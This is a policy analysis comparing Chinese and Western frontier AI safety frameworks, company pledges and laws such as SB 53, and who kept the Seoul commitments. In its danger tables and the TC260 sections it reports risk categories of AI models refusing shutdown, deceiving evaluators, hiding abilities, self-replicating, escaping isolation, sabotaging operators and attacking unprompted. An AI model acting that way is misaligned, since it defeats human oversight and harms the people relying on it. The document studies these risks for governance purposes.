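# Where Chinese and Western frontier AI safety documents agree on technical substance

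## The documents, who issued them and what force they have

Frontier AI means general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability, together with the agents that developers build on them. Since 2023, governments, standards bodies and companies in China, Europe and the United States have written documents about the severe harm such models might do. The recurring dangers are help with making a biological weapon, cyberattacks that need little human effort, and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably correct, limit or stop an AI system. The authors range from ministers at a summit to a company's safety staff. Some of the documents are backed by fines, while others have no penalty.

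Chinese and Western texts use many of the same words, but it is harder to tell whether their technical content matches, and this depends partly on the kind of document each one is.

### Three families of documents

China's most prominent text on AI risk is the AI Safety Governance Framework, issued by the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260). The committee drafts AI security standards under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's regulator of the internet, data and AI. It published version 1.0 of the framework on 9 September 2024, according to *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), a bulletin from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards work. Version 2.0, published a year later, added a class of "derivative" risks, such as job losses and pressure on energy supplies, and sorted risks into five grades,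 according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*.

TC260 released the current version of its framework, 3.0, on 14 September 2026 at the opening of the national cybersecurity week, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Commentary from 2024 and 2025, including most of the careful English-language analysis, therefore discusses superseded text. The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) notes AI's move from answering questions to carrying out tasks, and an appendix covers managing the risks of agents. The framework also calls for vigilance about models that improve themselves faster than people can foresee or control.

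GB/T 45654-2025, a Chinese national standard in effect since November 2025, sets basic security requirements for generative AI services open to the Chinese public. It covers training data, models and safety measures, and much of it concerns the content those services produce. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, first published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, or Shanghai framework. Of the Chinese documents, it is the closest in form to a Western company's safety policy, with a "red line" for intolerable risk and a "yellow line" for early warning.

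Few of the documents are international. At Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, 28 countries (including the United States and China) and the European Union signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. Six months later, at the Seoul summit, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish policies on severe risk. Four more had joined by December 2025, when the evaluation group METR published its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR counted twelve developers that had published such a policy by then, none of them Chinese.

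Almost every comparison includes the same three of those twelve policies: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Anthropic's has changed the most. The company rewrote it in February 2026, and Anthropic (2026) lists several later revisions on its policy page, the latest effective on 8 July. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has chapters on a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and outside review of those reports. METR's survey quotes version 2.2, so its Anthropic excerpts show what the company promised in 2025. The survey uses version 2 of OpenAI's framework and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's.

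The remaining Western documents come from public authorities. The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter shows developers of the most capable models how to comply with the EU's AI Act. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) on 19 December 2025 and a final, amended version on 27 March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amendment brought several of the act's definitions into line with California's.

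| Document | Issuer | Version or date | Force in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TC260 framework | TC260, with CAC guidance | 3.0, September 2026 | Official guidance, not binding |
| GB/T 45654-2025 | China's national standards authorities | In effect since November 2025 | Recommended standard |
| Shanghai framework | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | First published July 2025 | Voluntary |
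| Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | November 2023 | Political statement |
| Seoul commitments | 16 companies at first, 20 by December 2025 | May 2024 | Voluntary promise |
| Responsible Scaling Policy | Anthropic | 3.4, July 2026 | Voluntary |
| Preparedness Framework | OpenAI | Version 2 as of December 2025 | Voluntary |
| Frontier Safety Framework | Google DeepMind | 3.0 as of December 2025 | Voluntary |
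| EU Code of Practice | European Commission | July 2025 | Voluntary means of meeting a binding law |
| SB 53 | State of California | In effect since January 2026 | Binding |
| RAISE Act | State of New York | Final text, March 2026 | Enacted; binding from 1 January 2027 |

### Which documents bind

SB 53 is the only document in the table that is itself a binding law in December 2026. New York's registration portal opened in November, and Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) describes the state's act as taking effect, but its duties begin on 1 January 2027, which is also the deadline for developers to register. Illinois has enacted a third law of this type, which also starts in 2027; the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three. All three could be short-lived, because Senate negotiators were working in September 2026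 on a federal bill that would override state AI laws, as Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

California's law requires large developers to write a framework, publish it and comply with it. Each developer defines the thresholds in its own framework, and the law sets no level of dangerous ability that every model must stay below. New York's legislators adopted the same wording. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer commits a violation if it "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

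The statute does not turn every company policy into law, because a developer can write one document for the statute and keep a broader one outside it. Anthropic did so in December 2025, when it published a separate compliance framework for California. In its February announcement of the rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) still called that policy voluntary.

The EU AI Act binds developers that place general-purpose models on the EU market. Signing the Code of Practice gives them one recognised way to show that they comply. A company that does not sign must show by other means that it meets the same legal duties.

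China has no general AI statute. Legislators added a clause on AI when they revised the Cybersecurity Law in 2025, but the newsletter *AI Safety in China* found no new binding duties for developers in it. After issuing its rules on generative AI, the regulator, the CAC, did not rush to write more binding rules and has kept its influence through TC260's yearly updates, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*.

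The TC260 framework is advisory, but that does not mean Chinese companies can ignore it. In an interview in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, described version 3.0 as guidance with no mandatory force, but one that regulators can measure companies against. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) compared version 2.0 with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary AI risk framework. They expected China to turn such guidance into binding standards and regulatory tools much faster than the United States would.

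There is some evidence that Chinese authorities turn this kind of advice into obligation. TC260 drafted a plan of supporting standards four months after version 1.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, and within the following nine months the authorities had put some of those standards into effect. However, those standards dealt with labels on AI-generated content, and content control has driven China's binding AI rules from the start. The authorities have less of a record of making advice binding when it concerns biological weapons or loss of control.

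GB/T 45654-2025 is a recommended standard, as the "T" in its number indicates, but providers of generative AI services to the public have good reason to follow it. China's 2023 rules on generative AI bind these providers, and the standard describes how to satisfy the regulator under those rules.

These differences limit what a comparison can prove. The TC260 framework is best compared with NIST's voluntary guidance, and the Shanghai framework with an American company's policy. Comparing either with SB 53, a California law, can lead readers to treat a Chinese "should" as equal to a Californian "shall". It can also lead them to infer that the Chinese government rejects a duty because a Chinese guideline omits it, when the guideline was never meant to impose duties.

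### A common sequence, and the terms it uses

Most of these documents name a danger, set a limit, prescribe a test to show whether a model has reached it, state what the developer must do if it has, and ask for a report, in that order. Under OpenAI's policy, for example, the company first works out how a model could contribute to severe harm in a given field. It then describes the ability that would make such harm meaningfully more likely, tests for it, and holds back a model that has it until safeguards are in place. New York's legislators listed the contents of a developer's framework in nearly the same order: thresholds, mitigations that follow from the test results, a review before release, and a response to incidents.

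The other documents fit this pattern less closely. The Bletchley signatories mostly named dangers and promised to cooperate. TC260 describes its approach as classifying risks, answering them with technical measures and governing them as a whole, which gives more room to naming dangers and responding to them than to the limit that comes between those steps. It grades risks by the setting in which people use a system, the system's level of intelligence and the scale of its use. The European Commission's code instead asks developers to define risk tiers by what a model can do, and at least one tier must be beyond what the model can do now.

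Three technical terms come up at almost every step.

A **capability threshold** is a defined level of dangerous ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry when it can meaningfully help a novice (someone with only basic training in a relevant field) create a known biological or chemical threat. A model can reach the threshold before anyone has misused it. Compute thresholds, by contrast, apply rules to a model based on how much computation was used to train it.

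**Uplift** is how much further a person gets towards a harmful goal with the model than with other available tools. For example, two groups of biology students might attempt the same difficult laboratory procedure, both with textbooks and a search engine but only the second with an AI model. If a fifth of the first group and half of the second succeed, the difference is the model's uplift. A model that only repeats the textbooks gives almost no uplift, even if its answers look alarming. The result depends heavily on the baseline, meaning the tools the model is compared with. OpenAI uses the tools of 2021, while Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI. If the baseline instead includes last year's models, each new model can look nearly harmless while the total help available keeps growing.

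A **dangerous capability evaluation** tests whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm, even if it would normally refuse. OpenAI ran one on deep research, an agent it released in early 2025. It tested versions without the safeguards and judged them "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. The released product would have refused many of the same requests. A refusal test, which counts how often a model declines harmful requests, measures how well the safeguards hold but shows little about what the model could do for someone who got past them.

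### One Chinese word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) can mean either "safety" or "security", so a translator has to choose. In English writing on AI, safety usually refers to accidents and failures of the system itself, while security refers to protection against deliberate attackers and, by extension, protection of the state. TC260 calls its document a "safety" framework in English, but the same word is translated as "security" in the committee's own name, where *wangluo anquan* is "cybersecurity". The law firm Haynes Boone used "security" for the framework's title in *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework*.

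Translating *anquan* as "safety" can hide part of its meaning, as it does in the opening principle of version 3.0. The official English heading is "Be inclusive and prudent to ensure safety", which an English-speaking engineer would expect to introduce a paragraph about models that malfunction or cause harm. The Chinese paragraph ends by telling readers to hold the *anquan* bottom line and to act promptly on risks to the public's lawful rights, the public interest, national *anquan* and the survival and development of humanity. An English translator would write "national security" there, so the English reader loses the link to "safety" in the heading. The Chinese reader sees the same word in both places and so understands that the principle also protects the security of the state.

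TC260's framework lists supply-chain risk under "Inherent safety risks of AI", next to hallucinations and poisoned training data. It describes this as certain countries using export controls and technological monopolies to cut off chips, software and services. In Washington that is trade and security policy, and hardly anyone there would call it a safety risk inherent in AI.

"Safety" in these texts covers more than state security. The same chapter addresses models that deceive their evaluators, hide their abilities or refuse a user's instructions, which are central worries of Western safety researchers too. In a commentary on version 2.0 reported by China Daily (2025), Wang Yingchun, a researcher at Shanghai AI Laboratory, described the framework as guarding national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity. Comparing the number of "safety" measures in Chinese and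 Western documents will therefore overstate the overlap, unless the reader first checks what each measure is for.

### Four questions

Two documents can agree in four separate respects:

1. **Same danger.** Do the authors have the same harm in mind, arising in the same way?
2. **Same limit.** Do they place the unacceptable level at the same point?
3. **Same measurement.** Would their tests give the same verdict on the same model?
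4. **Same required action.** Must a developer do the same thing once a model reaches the limit?

Danger is the easiest thing for the documents to agree on, because doing so commits nobody to a number, a test or an expense. Little may follow from that agreement, as the example of biological weapons shows. Version 2.0 of the TC260 framework warns that extremists and terrorists could obtain knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons through AI, and OpenAI's document raises much the same concern.

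The two documents set different limits. OpenAI's threshold is a degree of help to a novice. TC260's three grading factors (setting, intelligence and scale) do not include biological skill, so a model could cross OpenAI's threshold without any change in its TC260 grade. To apply OpenAI's threshold, a tester has to compare what the same person can achieve with and without the model. One of the countermeasures in TC260's version 2.0, which Sheehan and Singer quote, was to keep sensitive data on such weapons out of training. An inspector would check that by examining the data, perhaps without running the model. The required actions also come at different times, since a developer filters data before the model exists and withholds a model after a test has gone badly. A developer could sensibly do both, but a laboratory that met every requirement of one document could still fall short of the other.

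Documents can also recommend the same action without clearly sharing a concern about the same danger. Eleven of the twelve policies in METR's survey include measures to protect model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, and several of the companies justify this by what a thief could do with a dangerous model. TC260 also lists weight theft, but as a risk to computing facilities, alongside hijacked training runs and interrupted computation. Engineers on both sides might use the same security measures. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone may download, theft is no longer a concern, but any dangerous ability the model has is available to everyone.

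## Company safety commitments made at summits, and who kept them

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 are the only frontier safety text that companies from both China and the West have signed. The signatories promised to set limits and act on them, which goes further than naming dangers. They also accepted a deadline, so readers can check who met it.

### What the companies promised in Seoul

The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists the 16 original signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. Zhipu, a Beijing developer now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among them. Among other commitments, each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework on severe risks before the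 next summit, which France held in February 2025.

Under clause I, a company assesses a model's risks before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It considers how well its safeguards work and, where appropriate, what outside testers have found.

Under Clause II, each company sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and monitors whether a model has crossed them or is getting close. It explains how it chose the thresholds and gives specific examples. Home governments should have a say "as appropriate". A company may define its thresholds by what a model can do, by an estimate of risk, by the safeguards in place or by the setting of use, as long as it is possible to tell when a model has crossed one. The two governments did not set a common level or unit, so one signatory could set its threshold at a model that helps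 a novice make a known pathogen, and another at an estimated probability of mass casualties. Both would comply, but an outsider would struggle to tell which threshold was stricter.

Under Clauses III and IV, companies state how they will keep risk below the thresholds, for instance by changing how a model behaves or by protecting unreleased weights from theft. They develop or deploy a model further only if they judge that the risk left after safeguards stays below the thresholds. "In the extreme", if no safeguard can achieve that, they do not develop or deploy the model at all. For example, if tests show that a model could guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, the company may add filters and test again. If users can still get past the filters and the remaining risk is above the threshold, the company has promised not to release the model.

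The other four clauses support these. Companies agree to keep investing in their methods (V), assign responsibility and resources inside the firm (VI), report publicly on how they carry out the commitments (VII) and explain how outsiders are involved (VIII). They may withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information, but should still share more with trusted parties such as their home governments.

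Under the commitments, the signatories' approaches "may evolve", provided that the companies explain the changes publicly. The governments appointed no inspector and set no penalty, so each company judges its own compliance.

Four more companies signed just before the Paris summit. MLex (2025) reported on 7 February that they were Nvidia, Magic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI. That made 20 signatories, three of them Chinese. Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Tencent did not sign. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that the organisers had approached Chinese companies before the Seoul summit.

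### The Chinese industry pledge

By then, many of China's leading developers had signed a pledge at home. On 24 December 2024, 17 companies endorsed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). The alliance is an industry consortium that takes guidance from China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Its main partner is the ministry's think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). The signatories were Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, China Mobile, China Telecom's AI subsidiary, DeepSeek, Fourth Paradigm, Huawei, iFlytek, Megvii, MiniMax, SenseTime, Tencent, Volcano Engine (ByteDance's cloud business), Zhipu, 01.AI and the security company 360. They include all three Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments.

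The two texts share some identical wording, and Singer concluded that the Seoul text had probably inspired the Chinese one directly. A revised version, CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), followed at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. CnAISDA, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of universities, laboratories and think tanks that presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes.

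| Subject | Seoul, May 2024 | China, December 2024 | China, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | Internal and external, for severe and novel threats | Specialist team, before each release or update | Unchanged |
| Security | Unreleased model weights, insider threats | Training data, user data, infrastructure | Unchanged |
| Transparency | Capabilities, limitations, progress on the commitments | Capabilities, limitations, safety measures | Unchanged |
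| Open-source releases | No specific promise | "Appropriate" safety measures | Unchanged |
| Threshold for intolerable risk | Yes, chosen by each company | No, only "risk baselines" | No |
| Promise to halt | Yes | No | No |
| Published framework on severe risks | Yes, by February 2025 | No | No |

Companies promised in both texts to red-team their models, which means deliberately attacking them to find weaknesses. The Seoul signatories look for severe threats, while the Chinese signatories give priority to a large model's general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and to its performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. A Chinese team could test all of these priorities thoroughly without asking the model about pathogens.

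The security clauses differ in a similar way. The Chinese promises are more detailed and cover poisoned training data, encryption, access controls, regular penetration tests and an emergency plan for infrastructure. They do not mention model weights, which the Seoul companies specifically promised to protect. The Chinese companies also promised to take safety measures when they release open-source models. The Seoul signatories made no specific promise about this, although Meta and Mistral were publishing open-weight models at the time.

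The two lists match most closely on transparency. Companies on both lists agreed to tell the public what their models can do, where they fall short and what they are suitable for.

The commitments differ most on limits. Chinese signatories promised only to set "realistic" baselines for safety risk. The Chinese wording is closer to "baselines that fit actual needs", which leaves the choice to the company. The clause doesn't tie baselines to severe harm or set any consequence for a model that fails to meet them, and neither Chinese version includes a promise to stop. Singer's plausible inference is that the motive is economic, since Beijing wants AI to lift growth and red lines might look like a return to its earlier crackdown on technology companies.

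The July 2025 revision gave more attention to misuse and less to control. In December the companies had promised to assess "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots. The drafters removed that phrase and added a promise to assess and prevent misuse in "high-risk scenarios", without naming any. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) reports that CAICT's head, Yu Xiaohui, did name some at the same session, warning about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The drafters also added a seventh clause, on international cooperation, under which companies share their experience of assessing and reducing risk.

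Accounts differ on which companies back this version. Concordia AI counts the original 17 plus five newcomers (Honor, Sangfor, Vivo, Qi An-Xin and ZTE). AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes DeepSeek as conspicuously absent from the second round.

### Who published a framework

Twelve developers had a published policy in December 2025, and all of them had signed the Seoul commitments. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had signed and published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. METR left IBM and Samsung out of the twelve because IBM had summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung's published framework was for AI that runs on its devices. By this count, 12 of the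 17 non-Chinese signatories published a policy and none of the three Chinese ones did. When the UK government announced the agreement in 2024, it highlighted the promise by companies from China and the United Arab Emirates not to develop or deploy models whose risks they could not contain. It named Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute, which both later missed the deadline for publishing a policy.

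Some of the twelve published policies lack the main elements of the Seoul text. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR found capability thresholds in nine, conditions for halting deployment in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. The missing elements varied by company. Naver had conditions for halting deployment but no capability thresholds, while Magic had thresholds and conditions for halting development but none for halting deployment. Only Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had all three, so by that count six of the 20 signatories had put in writing the core of what clauses II and IV call for.

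*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the same twelve policies in more detail. It scored each company on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. These figures do not measure how much of the Seoul promise each company kept. The criteria come from industries with decades of practice, and the scores reflect only whether a commitment was on paper, not its quality or whether the company acted on it.

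A more useful figure may be 54%, the score a hypothetical company would get by adopting the best practices found among the twelve. That is three times the median, and at least one of the twelve has already agreed to each practice.

Clause II was meant to make companies define how much risk they would tolerate, but every company's policy scored below 25% on this, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Most policies also hedged on major decisions such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider". Such wording makes it hard to tell when a company has broken a promise.

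The companies also scored poorly on internal oversight. Seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated risk executive was zero. The Chinese pledge is more specific on this point, since each signatory agreed to name a leader responsible for AI safety.

The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, looked for policies outside METR's twelve. In November 2025 it found no public safety framework from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. Z.ai had promised in Seoul to publish one and was nine months late. DeepSeek and Alibaba had signed only the Chinese pledge, which didn't commit them to publishing one.

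Z.ai did have some unpublished safety arrangements. The institute recorded 20 to 30 full-time technical staff working on safety, and a written policy of promptly telling the regulator when tests put a model above the company's "unacceptable-risk" threshold. OpenAI had no written requirement to notify anyone outside the company in that situation. Z.ai's policy suggests that it has the kind of threshold clause II describes, but the text is not public, so outsiders cannot tell where the threshold lies or whether it concerns pathogens or politically sensitive answers.

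### What changed in 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers evidence up to 3 June, still found no published framework from Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek or Z.ai. Mistral, a Seoul signatory based in France, had none either. The institute's reviewers gave Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai a D- for their safety frameworks, and DeepSeek and Mistral an F. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-.

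Later in the year, Chinese developers showed signs of changing their practices. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 model in September. In October, it reported a new safety department at ByteDance and limits on the cyberattack abilities of Moonshot's Kimi model. Moonshot is on neither the Seoul list nor the Chinese one, so a missing signature is weak evidence that a company takes no safety measures.

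According to the Future of Life Institute, four Western companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold. Some of them made restraint depend on what competitors do. The institute urged Anthropic to reverse the change it made in February in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that reviewers accused the companies of "moving the goalposts".

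During the same months, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. All three made this conditional on well-resourced developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time and on terms that others could verify. There is a case for that condition, because one company's pause may achieve little if a less careful rival carries on. But in clause IV, agreed in Seoul, each company promised to hold back a model it could not make safe enough, with no exception for what its competitors did.

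The Seoul text lets companies change their approaches, but only if they publicly explain why. Stelling and colleagues had already found revisions in 2025 that weakened commitments without a clear justification.

The leading Western policies moved closer to the Chinese pledge on halting in 2026, mainly because the Western companies weakened their own commitments to halt. Western policies became fuller in other respects. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated longer frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached.

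### Whether signing was cheap

A sceptic can fairly say that companies gave up nothing by signing, that nobody checked whether they complied, and that the three Chinese firms that joined the Seoul commitments, Zhipu at the summit and the other two in February 2025, took the credit without publishing a framework. The same criticism applies well beyond China. Five non-Chinese signatories also failed to publish a full framework, and four of the best-known companies that did publish one later loosened its most demanding part.

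Defenders of the Chinese companies reply that these firms answer mainly to regulators and state-backed laboratories, so a public document is the wrong place to look for their commitments. There is some evidence for this. Singer argues that the Chinese pledge carries more weight than a purely private promise because of the ministry behind CAICT. He also points to the precedent of working groups in the same industry alliance, whose recommendations and self-discipline pledge in 2019 and 2020 formed the basis for China's binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

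CAICT also followed up on the pledge by asking signatories to send details of their safety teams and test datasets by 15 March 2025, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). It encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk, citing OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies. The public result was a website with short summaries of 43 common practices, which Concordia AI found too generic to reveal much about any one company. In July 2025 CAICT also released evaluations of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, but ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) notes that most of the results CAICT has reported are anonymous. Chinese companies do seem to report on their safety practices, but little of what they report is public.

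The value of this reply depends on what regulators ask about. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), which draws on conversations at the World AI Conference in July, reports that Chinese laboratories generally treated safety as a matter of compliance and that loss of control was largely absent from their priorities. It also reports that regulators were concerned mostly with information security and politically sensitive content. If that is right, a company could satisfy its regulator and still have done nothing about the risks in the Seoul text. The Future of Life Institute was harsher, calling deferring entirely to government guidance "complete passivity" as a strategy for highly advanced AI.

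The information from July may already be out of date. In September, Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and AI-related biological risks, and TC260 released version 3.0 of its framework a few days later. Companies that follow their regulator closely are likely to pay more attention to those risks as a result, but it is too early to tell whether they have.

The reply reasonably explains the silence of DeepSeek and Alibaba. It does not excuse Z.ai, MiniMax or 01.AI, which promised to publish a framework and did not, because foreign governments and competitors cannot check a private report to a regulator. Voluntary promises were also not the only pressure on Western companies, which expanded their frameworks in 2026 as legal deadlines approached. Governments press developers in both systems, but California's law requires large developers to publish their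 frameworks, while the Chinese arrangements mostly give information to the state.

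## Which dangers the documents name

Seven documents contain most of what Chinese and Western authors have put on record about severe AI risk: the TC260 framework, the Shanghai framework, the EU Code of Practice, California's SB 53, and the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All seven name chemical and biological weapons. For each of the other dangers below, at least one document leaves it out, treats it as a research question or covers only a narrower version of it.

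| Danger | TC260 framework 3.0 | Shanghai framework | EU Code of Practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Attack skills spread to unskilled people; agents attack unprompted | Cyber offence | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure | An attack by a model without meaningful human oversight |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Terrorists may acquire the knowledge (2025 wording) | Biological and chemical threats | Making such weapons easier to build or use, or more harmful | Expert-level help in creating or releasing a weapon |
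| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Nuclear weapons and missiles (2025 wording) | No category of its own | Same clause as chemical and biological | Same clause as chemical and biological |
| Loss of control | Models refuse shutdown, deceive testers, break isolation; AI escapes human control | Loss of control, including deception and self-replication | People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | A model evades the control of its developer or user |
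| Automated AI research | Preface warns of recursive self-improvement | "Uncontrolled autonomous AI R&D", in the companion test report | One possible source of loss of control | Not named |
| Large-scale manipulation | "Cognitive warfare" (2024 wording); emotional manipulation by humanlike robots | Large-scale persuasion and harmful manipulation | Distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or key decision-makers | Not named |

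The three companies' policies overlap less than their shared vocabulary suggests.

| Danger | Anthropic (February 2026 rewrite) | OpenAI (version 2) | Google DeepMind (version 3.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | No threshold of its own | Tracked category | Help to attackers |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Known weapons and new ones, as separate thresholds | Tracked category | Help to attackers with few resources |
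| Nuclear and radiological weapons | No threshold of its own | Research category | Same category as chemical and biological |
| Loss of control | Sabotage by a model that people rely on and give wide access | Research categories, including self-replication and undermining safeguards | A misaligned model interferes with its operators |
| Automated AI research | Automating or greatly speeding up the work of top research teams | "AI self-improvement", a tracked category | Speeding up or automating AI research |
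| Large-scale manipulation | No threshold of its own | No longer tracked | Harmful manipulation |

OpenAI sets thresholds and requires safeguards for its "tracked" categories. Its "research" categories are dangers it considers serious but does not think it can measure yet, or that do not yet meet its other criteria for tracking.

### Cyberattack, weapons and manipulation

In version 3.0, TC260 describes people with little technical skill launching complex cyberattacks by instructing a model in ordinary language. It also describes an agent that breaks its rules while working on a legitimate task, forms an intention to attack and carries out the attack by itself. Another entry covers the risk that defenses built on fixed rules and known attack patterns will fail, and that uneven progress in AI will upset the balance of capabilities in cyberspace.

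California's definition covers only attacks with no meaningful human oversight, so it would exclude a criminal who used a model to write ransomware and then spread it himself. TC260's description would cover him, and so would the European one if the attack were large and sophisticated enough. All three could cover the rogue agent.

Some Chinese officials see the cyber danger as coming from abroad. The day before TC260 released version 3.0, State Security Minister Chen Yixin warned that two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, might endanger important Chinese infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). An American company testing its own model for cyber skills and a Chinese minister worried about that model may agree on what it can do, but not necessarily on who needs protection from whom.

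TC260's wording on weapons has moved away from the Western idea of uplift. In the 2024 text, which SESEC reproduced in English, the committee warned, much as an American safety team might, that AI could greatly reduce the skill non-experts need to design, make and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. The 2025 version, as Sheehan and Singer quote it, concerns "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities", for instance through a model that retrieves outside documents. The two ideas overlap, but a model that reveals a lot of sensitive information may provide little uplift, and published facts alone can be enough for a model to provide it.

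Other Chinese texts cover fewer dangers. The State Council's arms control white paper of November 2025 described the risks of combining AI with dual-use chemicals as increasingly prominent. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, the paper's sections on nuclear, biological and cyber issues did not mention AI-driven risks. The newsletter suggests that the government singled out chemicals to highlight a workshop it had just co-hosted with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Chinese government bodies have raised AI-driven biological and nuclear risks elsewhere.

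Western documents differ on nuclear weapons. The Commission, California and Google DeepMind put them in one category with chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI lists nuclear and radiological risk as a research category. Anthropic's 2025 policy covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but its 2026 thresholds cover only chemical and biological ones. Nuclear weapons need fissile material, which is scarce and closely guarded, so information matters less than it does for chemical and biological weapons. TC260's text names missiles, which none of the Western documents mention.

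Positions have changed most on manipulation. In early 2024, OpenAI's policy tracked persuasion as a danger, while Chinese texts showed limited recognition of it as a dangerous model capability. OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025. Three months later, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI included large-scale persuasion in the Shanghai framework. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation that September as part of an expansion of its risk domains (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). The European Commission also kept manipulation. Disagreement about this danger is now as much among Western developers as between China and the West.

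### How TC260 classifies risk

The Western documents sort dangers mostly by the harm that results, while TC260 sorts them by source, so one Western category can be spread over several parts of the Chinese list.

Inherent risks arise in the technology itself: models, algorithms, data, computing facilities and the environment in which software runs. They include hallucinations, poisoned training data and models that deceive the people testing them. Application risks arise when people use, misuse or abuse AI. For agents, TC260 lists stolen credentials, misread intentions, hijacked tools and corrupted memory. Separate entries for robots and other embodied AI cover faulty perception, physical injury, close contact with people and failures that spread through a group. The new dangers to cybersecurity are also application risks.

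Derivative risks are the effects of AI on the world, including social structure, the environment, culture and ethics. TC260 also puts the possibility that AI escapes human control in this class, although it lists models that refuse instructions under inherent risks. It separates a model's behaviour from the ultimate consequence for humanity.

The classes of risk have grown with each edition. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng explains that version 1.0 dealt only with inherent and application risks, and that version 3.0 pays closer attention to agents and to AI with a physical body. Wen says the latest change was made because agents' actions in virtual space now have tangible effects in the real world.

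### From future scenario to reported behaviour

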